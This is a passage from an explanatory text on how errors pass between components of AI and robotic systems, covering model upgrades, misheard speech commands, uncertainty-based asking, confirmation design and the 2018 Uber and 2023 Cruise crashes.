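Wu and colleagues also tested a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. It starts with a pair of photographs from two cameras side by side. The shift in an object's position between the two photographs, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. Depth is a constant divided by the disparity, so the same error in disparity causes a much larger depth error for distant objects. If the constant is 400, an object at 10 metres has a disparity of 40 and one at 50 metres has a disparity of 8. Measuring each disparity as 1 too low would place the near object at 10.3 metres and the far one at 57 metres.

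The researchers trained one model to minimise the error in depth and another to minimise the error in disparity. They judged both by disparity error, which averaged 1.28 for the first model and 1.21 for the second. The second model was better only within 20 metres, where the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21. Beyond 20 metres, the error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2.

They then trained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, on each depth model's output. The table gives each detector's average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that is higher when the detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms.

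| Task | Detector | With the old depth model | With the new depth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, trained at all distances | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, trained at all distances | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, trained within 20 metres | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, trained within 20 metres | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

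Both car detectors got worse, though only by about one point. Wu and colleagues attribute this to upstream error, because most cars in the data are fairly far away, where the new depth model is less accurate. With the true depths, Point-RCNN scored 68.06, so improving depth estimates where the cars are can help a great deal.

The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the researchers tested pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the new depth model is more accurate. But they had trained the detectors on pedestrians at every distance. The new model's depths for distant pedestrians were noisier, which probably made it harder for Point-RCNN to learn to recognise pedestrians. When the researchers left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new depth model improved both detectors.

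That remedy helped one detector more than the other. With the new depth model and the narrower training, Frustum PointNet scored 46.14, up from its original 43.02. Point-RCNN only recovered to 34.20, close to its original 34.42.

Upstream developers can also optimise for the wrong user. Noise-removal software is meant to make speech sound better to people. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, added one such program to four speech recognisers and tested them on 500 recordings of mock medical consultations, with and without added noise. The noise removal raised the error rate in all 40 comparisons. In heavy background noise, the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper rose from 8.82% to 25.83%. The recognisers had learned from noisy recordings, and the researchers suspect that the program removed sounds they relied on. Nobody retrained the recognisers on the cleaned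 audio, so this may not be a self-defeating improvement in the strict sense. But a robot developer who buys a recogniser and adds noise removal would get the same result.

Search components for language models can also improve on average while their remaining errors become more harmful. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) studied the irrelevant passages that a search returns alongside useful ones. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, improved the search, but the irrelevant passages that still reached the top were more likely to mislead the language model. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found the same pattern with stronger search models. The final answers may still improve, because the language model also receives more useful passages.

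### Replacing the language model in a working application

Many developers now face this problem because they build on a language model that another company keeps replacing. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe a case at their own company, Tursio. Its search application turns questions into database operations and makes an average of 33 language model calls per query. Tursio had built it on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI then scheduled for shutdown. With the same prompts, the share of tests passed fell from 100% to 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 failed to sort results by date when a user asked about a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the application could not interpret.

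After the developers rewrote the prompts for GPT-4.1, it passed every test. Rewriting the prompts corresponds to retraining in Wu and colleagues' definition, so this upgrade was not self-defeating. The comparison also favoured the old model, because the developers had refined the original prompts until that model passed all the tests.

Model developers warn their customers about this. Tripathi and colleagues quote OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which says the model follows instructions more closely than its predecessors and infers fewer unstated rules. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* links to a separate guide for each recent Claude model. The one for Claude Fable 5.2 covers "prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models" (a harness is the software around a model). A *Model Migration Guide* for Claude 4.6 advises developers to tone down instructions such as "CRITICAL: YOU MUST", because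 that version follows prompts much more closely. Developers presumably wrote such instructions to compensate for a model that followed prompts less closely. Like the correction for the robot's arm, these instructions can overshoot when the original fault disappears.

Model updates are more likely to break requirements that the prompt doesn't state. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, listed 60 plausible requirements for three applications, such as a travel adviser that should mention visas. They wrote prompts that stated some and left out others, then compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. When the prompt left a requirement out, the chance of a drop of more than 20% was 5.9%, almost twice as high as when the prompt stated it. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim. But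 adding requirements to a prompt also reduced performance, by up to 19%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may cope better with long lists of requirements.

Upgrading to a newer model can still change results substantially, and the same upgrade can help or harm applications that do the same job, depending on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They kept the prompts fixed and tried successive versions from four model families. With a simple prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. With a prompt that broke the task into questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% and from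 50.4% to 51.4%.

With the simple prompt, the researchers reported a 28.0% rate of regressions, cases where GPT-4o Mini had matched the human grade and GPT-5 Mini did not. They describe this as a share of the old model's correct grades, but that would be too few regressions to account for the 20-point drop in agreement. It must be a share of all grades, which means that GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of what GPT-4o Mini had got right. The correlation with human grades fell much less, from 0.609 to 0.557 on one dataset and from 0.550 to 0.544 on the other. This suggests that the new model ranked the passages nearly as well but used the grading scale differently. A downstream program that only needed the ranking would have been little affected, while one that kept every passage graded 2 or higher might have behaved quite differently.

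Even a model's own developer can miss such an effect. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep replies short. Combined with other changes to the prompt, this made the assistant worse at coding. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. It now requires every change to this prompt to pass a broad set of tests for each model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*.

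### Updates designed to stay compatible

A new version of a component can score higher on average and still get many questions wrong that the old version got right. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the new version may have fixed the answers to 15% of the questions and broken the answers to 10%. Researchers call each broken answer a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which the language model Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, named the howler monkey.

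Work on compatible updates began before the current language models. *FlipGuard* (2024) traces it to a 2020 project on image search. The researchers wanted to compare a new model's output with output they had already stored, without reprocessing every old image. *MUSCLE* (2024) applies the idea to language models. It trains an adapter, a small add-on to the new model, to preserve answers that the old model got right. In one test of an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter cut negative flips from 10.3% to 6.1% of answers, and across all the tests it mostly kept the gains from updating. *Beyond Learning* (2026) investigates transplanting inner layers between models to restore lost skills without retraining. This approach assumes that a skill resides mainly in a few layers.

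Another option is to keep the old model and send it the questions the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of negative flips in small open models. The new model's confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to the same text more often added useful information. No sign was best for every task. The method also requires access to both models' internal figures, which companies that sell models over the internet often do not provide.

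Developers who cannot change the model can still control when their application moves to a new version. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping an application on one model version where the vendor allows it and rerunning all tests after any update. This only delays the change, sometimes briefly, because vendors shut down old versions. OpenAI gave Tursio a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k, but only three months' notice for GPT-4.5-preview.

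### When upgrades do help

Most of these studies also include upgrades that worked. Wu and colleagues say that improving an upstream model often improves the models downstream. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, successive Llama versions agreed more closely with human graders under both prompts. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash caused few regressions (2.3%) with the simple prompt.

Some developers rely on this tendency. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, built a program for systems that make several language-model calls. It assigns the best available model to each call, one call at a time. The resulting systems were 5% to 70% more accurate than those that used a single model for every call. In one task, the system had to find a particular problem in a large table and then solve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right problem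 but made mistakes in solving it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved problems without error but sometimes picked the wrong one. With Claude finding the problem and Gemini solving it, the system got every answer right.

This approach assumes that improving one call never makes another worse, which the researchers acknowledge is not always true. The approach suits the table task because the two calls have a clear interface. There is exactly one right problem to pass on, just as a tax program has exactly one right income figure, so Gemini did not need to compensate for Claude's tendencies.

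Where the interface is less clear, developers can rule out one kind of harm by passing on both the old and the new output. The upstream error then cannot rise, because the best possible downstream model could ignore the new output and do as well as before. In the cup example, the robot would keep its china detector and still find every cup. But the developers have to run both versions, and the downstream model needs enough training examples to learn when to use each output.

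## How does a misread command lead to a wrong corrective action?

A corrective action is something a system does, such as braking, pulling over or making a new plan, because its software indicates that something has gone wrong. If the software has misread the situation, the correction can do more harm than the original problem.

Suppose the household robot is carrying a hot pan from the hob to the sink. A child runs into the kitchen, and the owner says "stop". The speech recogniser transcribes this as "drop". The dialogue manager turns that into a command to release the pan, and the planner opens the gripper. The detector then reports that the robot has lost the pan. This triggers a recovery routine written for objects that slip out of the gripper, and the arm reaches down for the pan.

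Each component had information that it did not pass on.

| Component | What it passed on | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | "drop" | "stop" was almost as likely |
| Dialogue manager | Release the object | The last command, to take the pan to the sink, was unfinished |
| Planner | Open the gripper | The release was deliberate |
| Object detector | Held object lost | The pan was on the floor beside a child |

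Either of the first two facts could have kept the pan in the gripper, and either of the last two could have kept the arm away from the child.

Dropping the pan was a spreading error, like fetching a cap instead of a cup. Reaching for it was an interaction failure, because the detector correctly registered that the pan had gone and the recovery routine did what its developers intended. The robot would have reached for the pan even if the owner had said "drop", so a better speech recogniser would not prevent the reaching. A real corrective action went wrong in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision while a pedestrian was still underneath it.

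### Drop, stop or ask

Suppose the recogniser gives "drop" a probability of 0.55 and "stop" a probability of 0.45. Suppose also that these figures are well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches actual frequency: of the answers given at 80%, 80% are right. Dropping the pan when the owner said "stop" costs 100, in whatever units the developers choose. Stopping when the owner said "drop" costs 5, and asking costs 2 either way. The expected costs are:

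- Drop: 0.45 × 100 = 45
- Stop: 0.55 × 5 = 2.75
- Ask: 2

The robot should therefore hold still and ask. A planner that receives only the likelier word will choose the worst of the three options.

Dropping is better than asking only if 100 times the probability of "stop" is less than 2, so the probability of "stop" must be below 2%. Stopping is better than asking if the probability of "drop" is below 40%. Otherwise, the robot should ask.

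An overconfident recogniser undoes this safeguard. If it gives "drop" a probability of 99% when the true probability is 55%, the robot calculates the expected cost of dropping the pan as 1 instead of 45 and drops it without asking.

Khan (2026), in *EarlyCommit*, measured this kind of overconfidence in a program that works out which object a speaker wants before the sentence is finished. After each word, the program chooses an object if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise waits or asks. Khan adjusted this confidence with a single number fitted to example instructions. The program chose the wrong object in 15.2% of instructions with unfamiliar wording when the examples used words from its training, and in 5.0% when the examples used words that were new to it.

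In the first case, predictions above 90% had an average confidence of 99.7% but were right only 82% of the time. With the losses assigned in the pan example, 99.7% confidence in "drop" would put the expected loss from dropping at 0.3, when it was really 18. Developers could easily choose the worse adjustment, because it looked better on familiar language. A stricter threshold would not necessarily help, since raising it from 85% to 95% changed no decisions even with the better adjustment. Khan tested the program on generated text, without a speech recogniser or a physical robot.

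The robot can sometimes work out which word was probably said, without asking, by considering what people usually say in that situation. Suppose owners say "stop" 20 times as often as "drop" when the robot is carrying a pan, and the recogniser's probabilities are calculated as if the two words were equally common. The odds of "drop" against "stop" are then 55/45 × 1/20, or about 0.06, so the probability of "drop" is about 6%. Stopping now has an expected loss of only 0.3, so the robot should stop without asking.

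### How much damage one wrong word does

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems are usually scored by their word error rate, roughly the share of words they get wrong, with every word weighted equally. Wang, Su and Xiong (2026), in *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, tested how different errors affect a language model that turns spoken requests into calls to software tools. With correct transcripts, the model made the right decision for 82.3% of 594 requests. With transcripts from three ASR systems, that fell to between 71.9% and 74.9%, although word error rates were only 6% to 8%.

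The researchers then took 210 of the requests and made one small edit at a time to the correct transcript.

| What they changed | Fall in correct decisions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A negation | 25.7 |
| A number | 21.9 |
| A name | 17.1 |
| A word or phrase that shows the intended action | 12.4 |
| Another value the tool needs | 9.5 |
| A function word, such as "the" | 2.9 |
| Other unimportant words | 1.4 |

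Changing "stop" to "drop" belongs in the fourth row. The loss in that row may be fairly small because the rest of a sentence often shows what the speaker wants, but a one-word command gives no such context.

Checking the format of the model's output would have missed most of these errors. The edits turned 216 correct decisions into wrong ones. In 162 of these (75%), the model chose the wrong tool, gave a wrong value, or was wrong about whether to use a tool at all. The other 54 had a malformed call or badly structured arguments. Wang and colleagues used synthetic speech and a small language model, but a second small model showed nearly the same pattern.

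A more capable language model does not necessarily recover information the speech recogniser has lost. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that speech errors lowered models' scores by similar amounts, even though some models were much better at answering questions. One wrong Korean character could change the question. Adding a general warning about transcription errors to the prompt barely helped, raising one model's accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and lowering another's by 3.5. Such a warning does not identify which word is wrong or what the speaker said instead.

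In *RealWebAssist* (2025), a test of assistants that carry out spoken instructions on websites, speech recognition and background noise together removed more than a third of an assistant's successes. The assistant completed only 10.3% of tasks even with perfect transcripts. Success fell by 1.9 points when a speech recogniser transcribed the original recordings. It fell by only another 1.9 points when background noise raised the word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1%. *RealWebAssist* suggests that the model used context to work out what people meant.

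Errors in transcribing speech can also trigger drastic actions. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) tested spoken commands for a group of drones. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed each command, and a small language model turned the transcript into an action and a target drone. With clear audio, the system got both the action and the drone right for only 50.6% of commands. Many errors came from words that sound alike, such as "drone too" for "drone two".

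Telling the language model to correct such words raised the figure to 70.5% and cut the rate of wrongly executed critical commands, such as "abort" and "land", from 32.0% to 7.4% in clear audio and from 41.4% to 15.3% in noisy audio. These rates do not predict performance in the field, because the voices were synthetic, some were hard even for people to understand, and the researchers deliberately corrupted some commands.

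A correct transcript can still lead to the wrong corrective action. "Stop what you are doing" could mean "suspend", which makes a drone hover, or "abort", which ends its mission and makes it return or land. Ameri and colleagues found that the language model sometimes confused the two.

Robots that pass an instruction straight to a learned model can have the same problem. *CoBoVLA* (2026) describes tests in which researchers reworded the command "put the bowl on top of the cabinet". When they replaced "cabinet" with "sideboard", the model interpreted 32 of 34 versions as "put the bowl on the plate". This model writes a readable plan of its movements first, so the mistake was visible before the robot moved. In a test of another system, *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that errors in interpreting speech led robots to put a cup "beside" the table.

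### Correct plans, unfinished tasks

A robot can also understand a command, make a correct plan and still fail. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, 2026) splits planning for a service robot into two language-model steps. The first assigns a command to one of 28 categories, such as fetching an object for the person who asked. The second receives the instructions for that category and produces one action at a time.

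In ten tasks on a real robot, every plan was correct but the robot completed only six. In one failure, the vision model did not find a bottle of green tea under the room's lighting, so the robot never tried to pick it up. In another, the robot had 30 seconds to identify a person by shirt colour and ran out of time, although the person was in view throughout. In a third, it misjudged its own position and began the next step from the wrong place. Recognition failures were the most common. Ten trials are too few to estimate failure rates, as Sim and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that a planning score can be much higher than the task completion rate.

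On a separate set of 100 commands, splitting the work into two steps raised the share of successful plans from 81% to 88% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 17% to 54% with the smaller Cogito-14B. But the researchers gave the second step the correct category instead of the first step's output, so these scores do not include mistakes that would pass from the first step to the second.

*Instruct2Act* (2026) reports a similar balance of causes for a robot arm that succeeded in 90% of 80 trials. Only two of the eight failures came from a wrong plan, while three came from perception or movement and three from general faults such as the system freezing.

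### When the failure check is wrong

Many robots check whether each action worked and make a new plan if it did not. If the check misses a failure, the robot carries on as if, for example, it were still holding a pan it has dropped. If the check raises a false alarm, the robot repairs something that was never broken.

*LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such mistakes matter. When a check reports a failure, its replanner uses a model that can interpret images to describe the camera image, explain what went wrong and write a new plan. The researchers tested it on simulated household tasks and changed the state of an object in about half of them, for example by leaving a microwave open. They then made the checks wrong at random in 5%, 10% or 15% of cases, reporting success as failure and failure as success. The table gives the share of tasks completed in familiar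 rooms.

| Share of checks that were wrong | Without replanning | With replanning |
|---|---|---|
| About 2.5% (the ordinary checker) | 33.04% | 44.64% |
| 5% | 24.55% | 34.38% |
| 10% | 17.41% | 25.45% |
| 15% | 12.50% | 22.32% |

Replanning helped at every error rate, by 8 to 12 percentage points. But with 10% of checks wrong, the robot did worse with replanning than with the ordinary checker and no replanning. One reason may be that a single task involves many checks. If each check has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a task with ten actions has a 40% chance of at least one wrong check.

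The new plan can also cause errors when the alarm is genuine. In a separate simulation, the robot arm sometimes dropped a block while building a tower. The replanner corrected the drop but sometimes also moved blocks already in the right place, particularly when it used a smaller model.

Replanning can correct an earlier mistake by another component, as in one test on a real robot arm. The instruction was to clear an apple and a lemon from a table. The detector had labelled a green pear as an apple, so the plan included picking it up. The gripper could not lift the pear, and the replanner at first had it try again. After the pear had turned slightly, the replanner recognized that it was not an apple and removed that step. The replanner caught the wrong label only because the gripper failed. The robot replanned successfully in 15 of 18 test series.

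Retrying does not help a robot that lacks the ability or information it needs. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that drops an object off a table, does not register the fall, and keeps trying to detect the object and pick it up. In the paper's system, the language model that plans the robot's actions can call a remote operator, who does the difficult step and then reports the result in plain words, for example that a towel is now on top of the other robot. Without that report, the robot would continue with a plan that no longer matches the room. In a trash-collecting test, the system made more progress than robots working alone, but when objects were hard to pick up, it made much less progress than robots that people controlled throughout.

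### Passing on several transcripts

A speech recogniser can pass its five best transcripts to the next component, which chooses between them, instead of passing on only one. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) compares this method with asking speakers to repeat themselves. The recordings came from distant microphones at meetings and dinner parties, where recognisers make many errors.

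Given five transcripts of each meeting recording, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash removed 6% of the word errors. Choosing the best of the five every time would have removed 28%, so the five often included a better transcript, but the model rarely identified it. Asking the speaker to repeat doubtful passages removed up to 23% of the errors, but this required about five interruptions a minute. Asking removed more errors than giving the model five transcripts only when there were nearly two or more interruptions a minute. The researchers simulated the replies with synthetic speech. When they instead used the speaker's original words from a close microphone, asking removed only 16% of the errors.

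A robot can use a list of possible transcripts without knowing which one is right. If "drop the pan" and "stop the pan" both appear near the top, the dialogue manager can detect that they call for different actions and ask the user which was meant. It doesn't need to ask when the candidates are "stop" and "stop it", because both call for the same action.

The robot's developers can also pass uncertainty to later components in other ways. In the drone system, the language model must lower its confidence by at least 0.1 whenever it has corrected a word, so that later steps can take the correction into account. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) found that a confidence score alone does not separate words that the recogniser misheard from words that the system did not understand. Its method diagnoses the cause of the uncertainty and asks a suitable question or suggests moving somewhere quieter.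 This cut word errors by 31% and improved the results of later components by 19%.

Another approach removes the transcript and gives the audio directly to the model that acts on it. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), accented speech lowered task completion by an average of 10 points in voice assistants with a separate recogniser, but caused no significant loss of accuracy in those that processed speech directly. Nan, Zhao and colleagues built a robot controller of this kind in *Late Breaking Results* (2026). It responded three times as fast as one with a separate recogniser and had competitive success rates.

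### KnowNo

Asking about everything would make the robot useless, so its developers need a rule for when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed one called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. For a target of 85%, it works roughly as follows:

1. The developers collect 400 example situations. In each one, a language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability.
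2. A person marks the right option in each example. The example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that option, so a high score means the model thought the right option unlikely.
3. The developers sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st, because 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Call this score q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
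5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

If q is 0.7, for example, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. It therefore keeps both "drop" (0.55) and "stop" (0.45), so it asks for clarification.

If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions among theirs, ignoring ties. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore 341/401, or just over 85%. The right option is in the set whenever this happens, which gives the guarantee.

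This reasoning holds even if the model's probabilities are not calibrated. A worse model leads to larger sets and more questions. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which tended to favour certain answer letters, the method still met its target but needed help in 86% of cases, versus 67% with their usual model. They also used a slightly stricter version of step 3, so that an unlucky choice of examples would rarely break the guarantee.

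In one test, a robot arm had to sort toy food by a person's preferences but was told only part of them. With a target of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of the tasks, while a robot that never asked completed 38%. But KnowNo asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to train the language model so that the sets are smaller and the robot asks less often. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists related work that separates ambiguous instructions from tasks that are merely difficult.

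KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of action, not its execution. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. Ren and colleagues state that the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its actions and that the language model's text input describes the objects correctly.

The method has further limits in the pan example. If the recogniser passes on only "drop", every action the language model suggests may involve dropping the pan. To cover such errors, the developers would have to collect their 400 examples through the real recogniser. Even then, the 85% is an average over all situations, so a robot could meet it while getting every command about hot pans wrong, if such commands were rare. The method also counts every mistake equally, although in this example a mistaken drop is 20 times as bad as a mistaken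 stop.

### When confirmation fails

A question protects the owner only if it reveals the misunderstanding. If the robot mishears "stop" as "drop" and asks "Shall I do that now?", the owner will say yes and the robot will drop the pan. "Stop, or drop the pan?" is clearer, but the owner has to answer with one of the two words the recogniser has just confused. "Should I keep hold of the pan?" is better, because "yes" and "no" sound different.

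Even a specific question may not match what the robot is about to do. *Robot Confirmation Generation and Action Planning Using Long-context Q-Former* (Hori, Masuyama and colleagues, 2025) describes models that watch a cooking video and produce both a plan for a robot and a sentence for a person to confirm. In one example, the correct action was to take fish out of the oil and drain it on a towel. An earlier model produced a sentence about draining patties on paper towels, but a plan to pick up a spring roll and put it in oil. A person who approved the sentence would not have been approving the plan. The paper's improved model got both right in this example. A safer design would build the question directly from the planned action.

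Deciding which commands need confirmation is also difficult. Ameri and colleagues propose that drone operators confirm every critical command, even when confidence is high. But the rule applies after the language model has interpreted the command, so if the model mistakes "abort" for the less drastic "suspend", the rule does not require confirmation.

For urgent commands, developers can bypass the planner. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes an arm that halts as soon as its recogniser produces the word "STOP". Other instructions reach the planner only if they end with "execute". If the recogniser misheard "stop" as "drop", the gripper would not open, but the arm would not halt either. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) found that speech-recognition errors caused most of one robot's failures to handle interruptions,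 and that the robot sometimes kept talking when it should have stopped. A physical stop button avoids recognition errors because it does not rely on speech.

People can also correct a robot without waiting for it to ask a question, and displaying the transcript is a simple way to help them. *Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter* (2025) describes an exchange in which a robot gave an odd answer and a bystander saw on its tablet that it had transcribed "look up" as "clean". The speaker then repeated the question, stressing the misheard words.

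In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) gave customers of a restaurant robot a single button to press when something went wrong. A language model then identified the mistake and made a new plan. Without the button, the robot served 21 of 38 orders correctly (55%), and most failures came from misheard orders or misidentified objects. With the button, it served 43 of 50 correctly (86%). Pressing the button led to a successful correction in eight of those orders. The other 35, or 70% of the total, were correct without a button press, so the button accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest may reflect chance or differences between the two groups of customers.

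Some customers at a special event were watching the robot closely but still missed its mistakes, so they never pressed the button. People at home would probably watch less closely. Confirmation also depends on someone being free to answer, and too many requests at once can overwhelm the people handling them, as happened to Waymo's robotaxi service during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

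## What have self-driving car failures shown about interfaces between components?

Self-driving cars keep detailed records of what their components compute, so after a crash investigators can trace an error from one component to the next. Three failures in the United States are especially well documented. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. In December 2025, during a power cut in the same city, Waymo robotaxis blocked traffic while they waited for remote staff to respond.

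### Uber, Tempe, March 2018

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, the car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

Uber's perception software used lidar (a laser scanner), radar and cameras to find objects, and labelled each one as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". A path predictor then estimated where each object would go, and a planner chose the car's movements. The predictor assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. It also used the object's earlier positions (its tracking history), but whenever the label changed, it stopped using the positions from before the change.

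The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. This table follows the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
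| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing from left to right. Her positions over a second or two would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane, but each time her label changed, the predictor started again without her earlier positions.

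Tracking history alone might not have been enough. When the label stayed the same briefly, as it did 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the predictor had a little history but still projected that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. The software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

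With 1.5 seconds left, the planner prepared to steer to the right of what the predictor had reported as a static object, but the pedestrian was walking towards that side. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, and the plan no longer worked.

### The second without braking

The software now treated the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one where avoiding a crash would take very hard or very sudden braking. It suppressed braking for one second, or until the employee took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

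After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which it could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Even if braking had started at once, it would have taken over a second to reach full strength, and the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. If braking had also built up at 20 metres per second cubed, the rate Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little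 over 20 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have reduced the impact speed much less without also raising the limit on build-up.

Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. Video showed that she had been looking down for five of the previous six seconds. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as her failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

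The interfaces between software components explain why so much depended on the employee, even though they were not the official cause. The predictor gave the planner the wrong path until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the planner then relied on the employee to handle the emergency without alerting her.

### Two braking systems

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software took control of the car. According to the NTSB, Uber and Volvo gave two reasons: their radars used the same frequencies, so each might misread the other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between commands from two systems.

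This is the same kind of conflict as the one between call waiting and call forwarding. Uber avoided it by disabling one of the two systems, but the NTSB found that Uber had not fully replaced the disabled functions, which removed a layer of protection.

Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and direction. The car avoided her in 17, usually because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system was also rated to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began, 1.4 seconds before impact.

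After the crash, Uber resolved the conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable, and kept an object's tracking history when its label changed.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. It reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. But this version also included other changes and labelled her correctly, so the simulation does not show whether keeping her tracking history would have saved her if the labels had still been wrong.

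The perception software never identified the woman, so it may share the blame for the crash, but the predictor's developers knew that labels could change, because they had written a rule for it. When her label changed, the rule discarded the positions that the sensors had already measured for her. The rule may have had a purpose, since a new label can mean that the software has confused two objects. But the predictor could have allowed for both a relabeled object and a different one, much as a dialogue manager can keep both "stop" and "drop" as possibilities.

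### Cruise, San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

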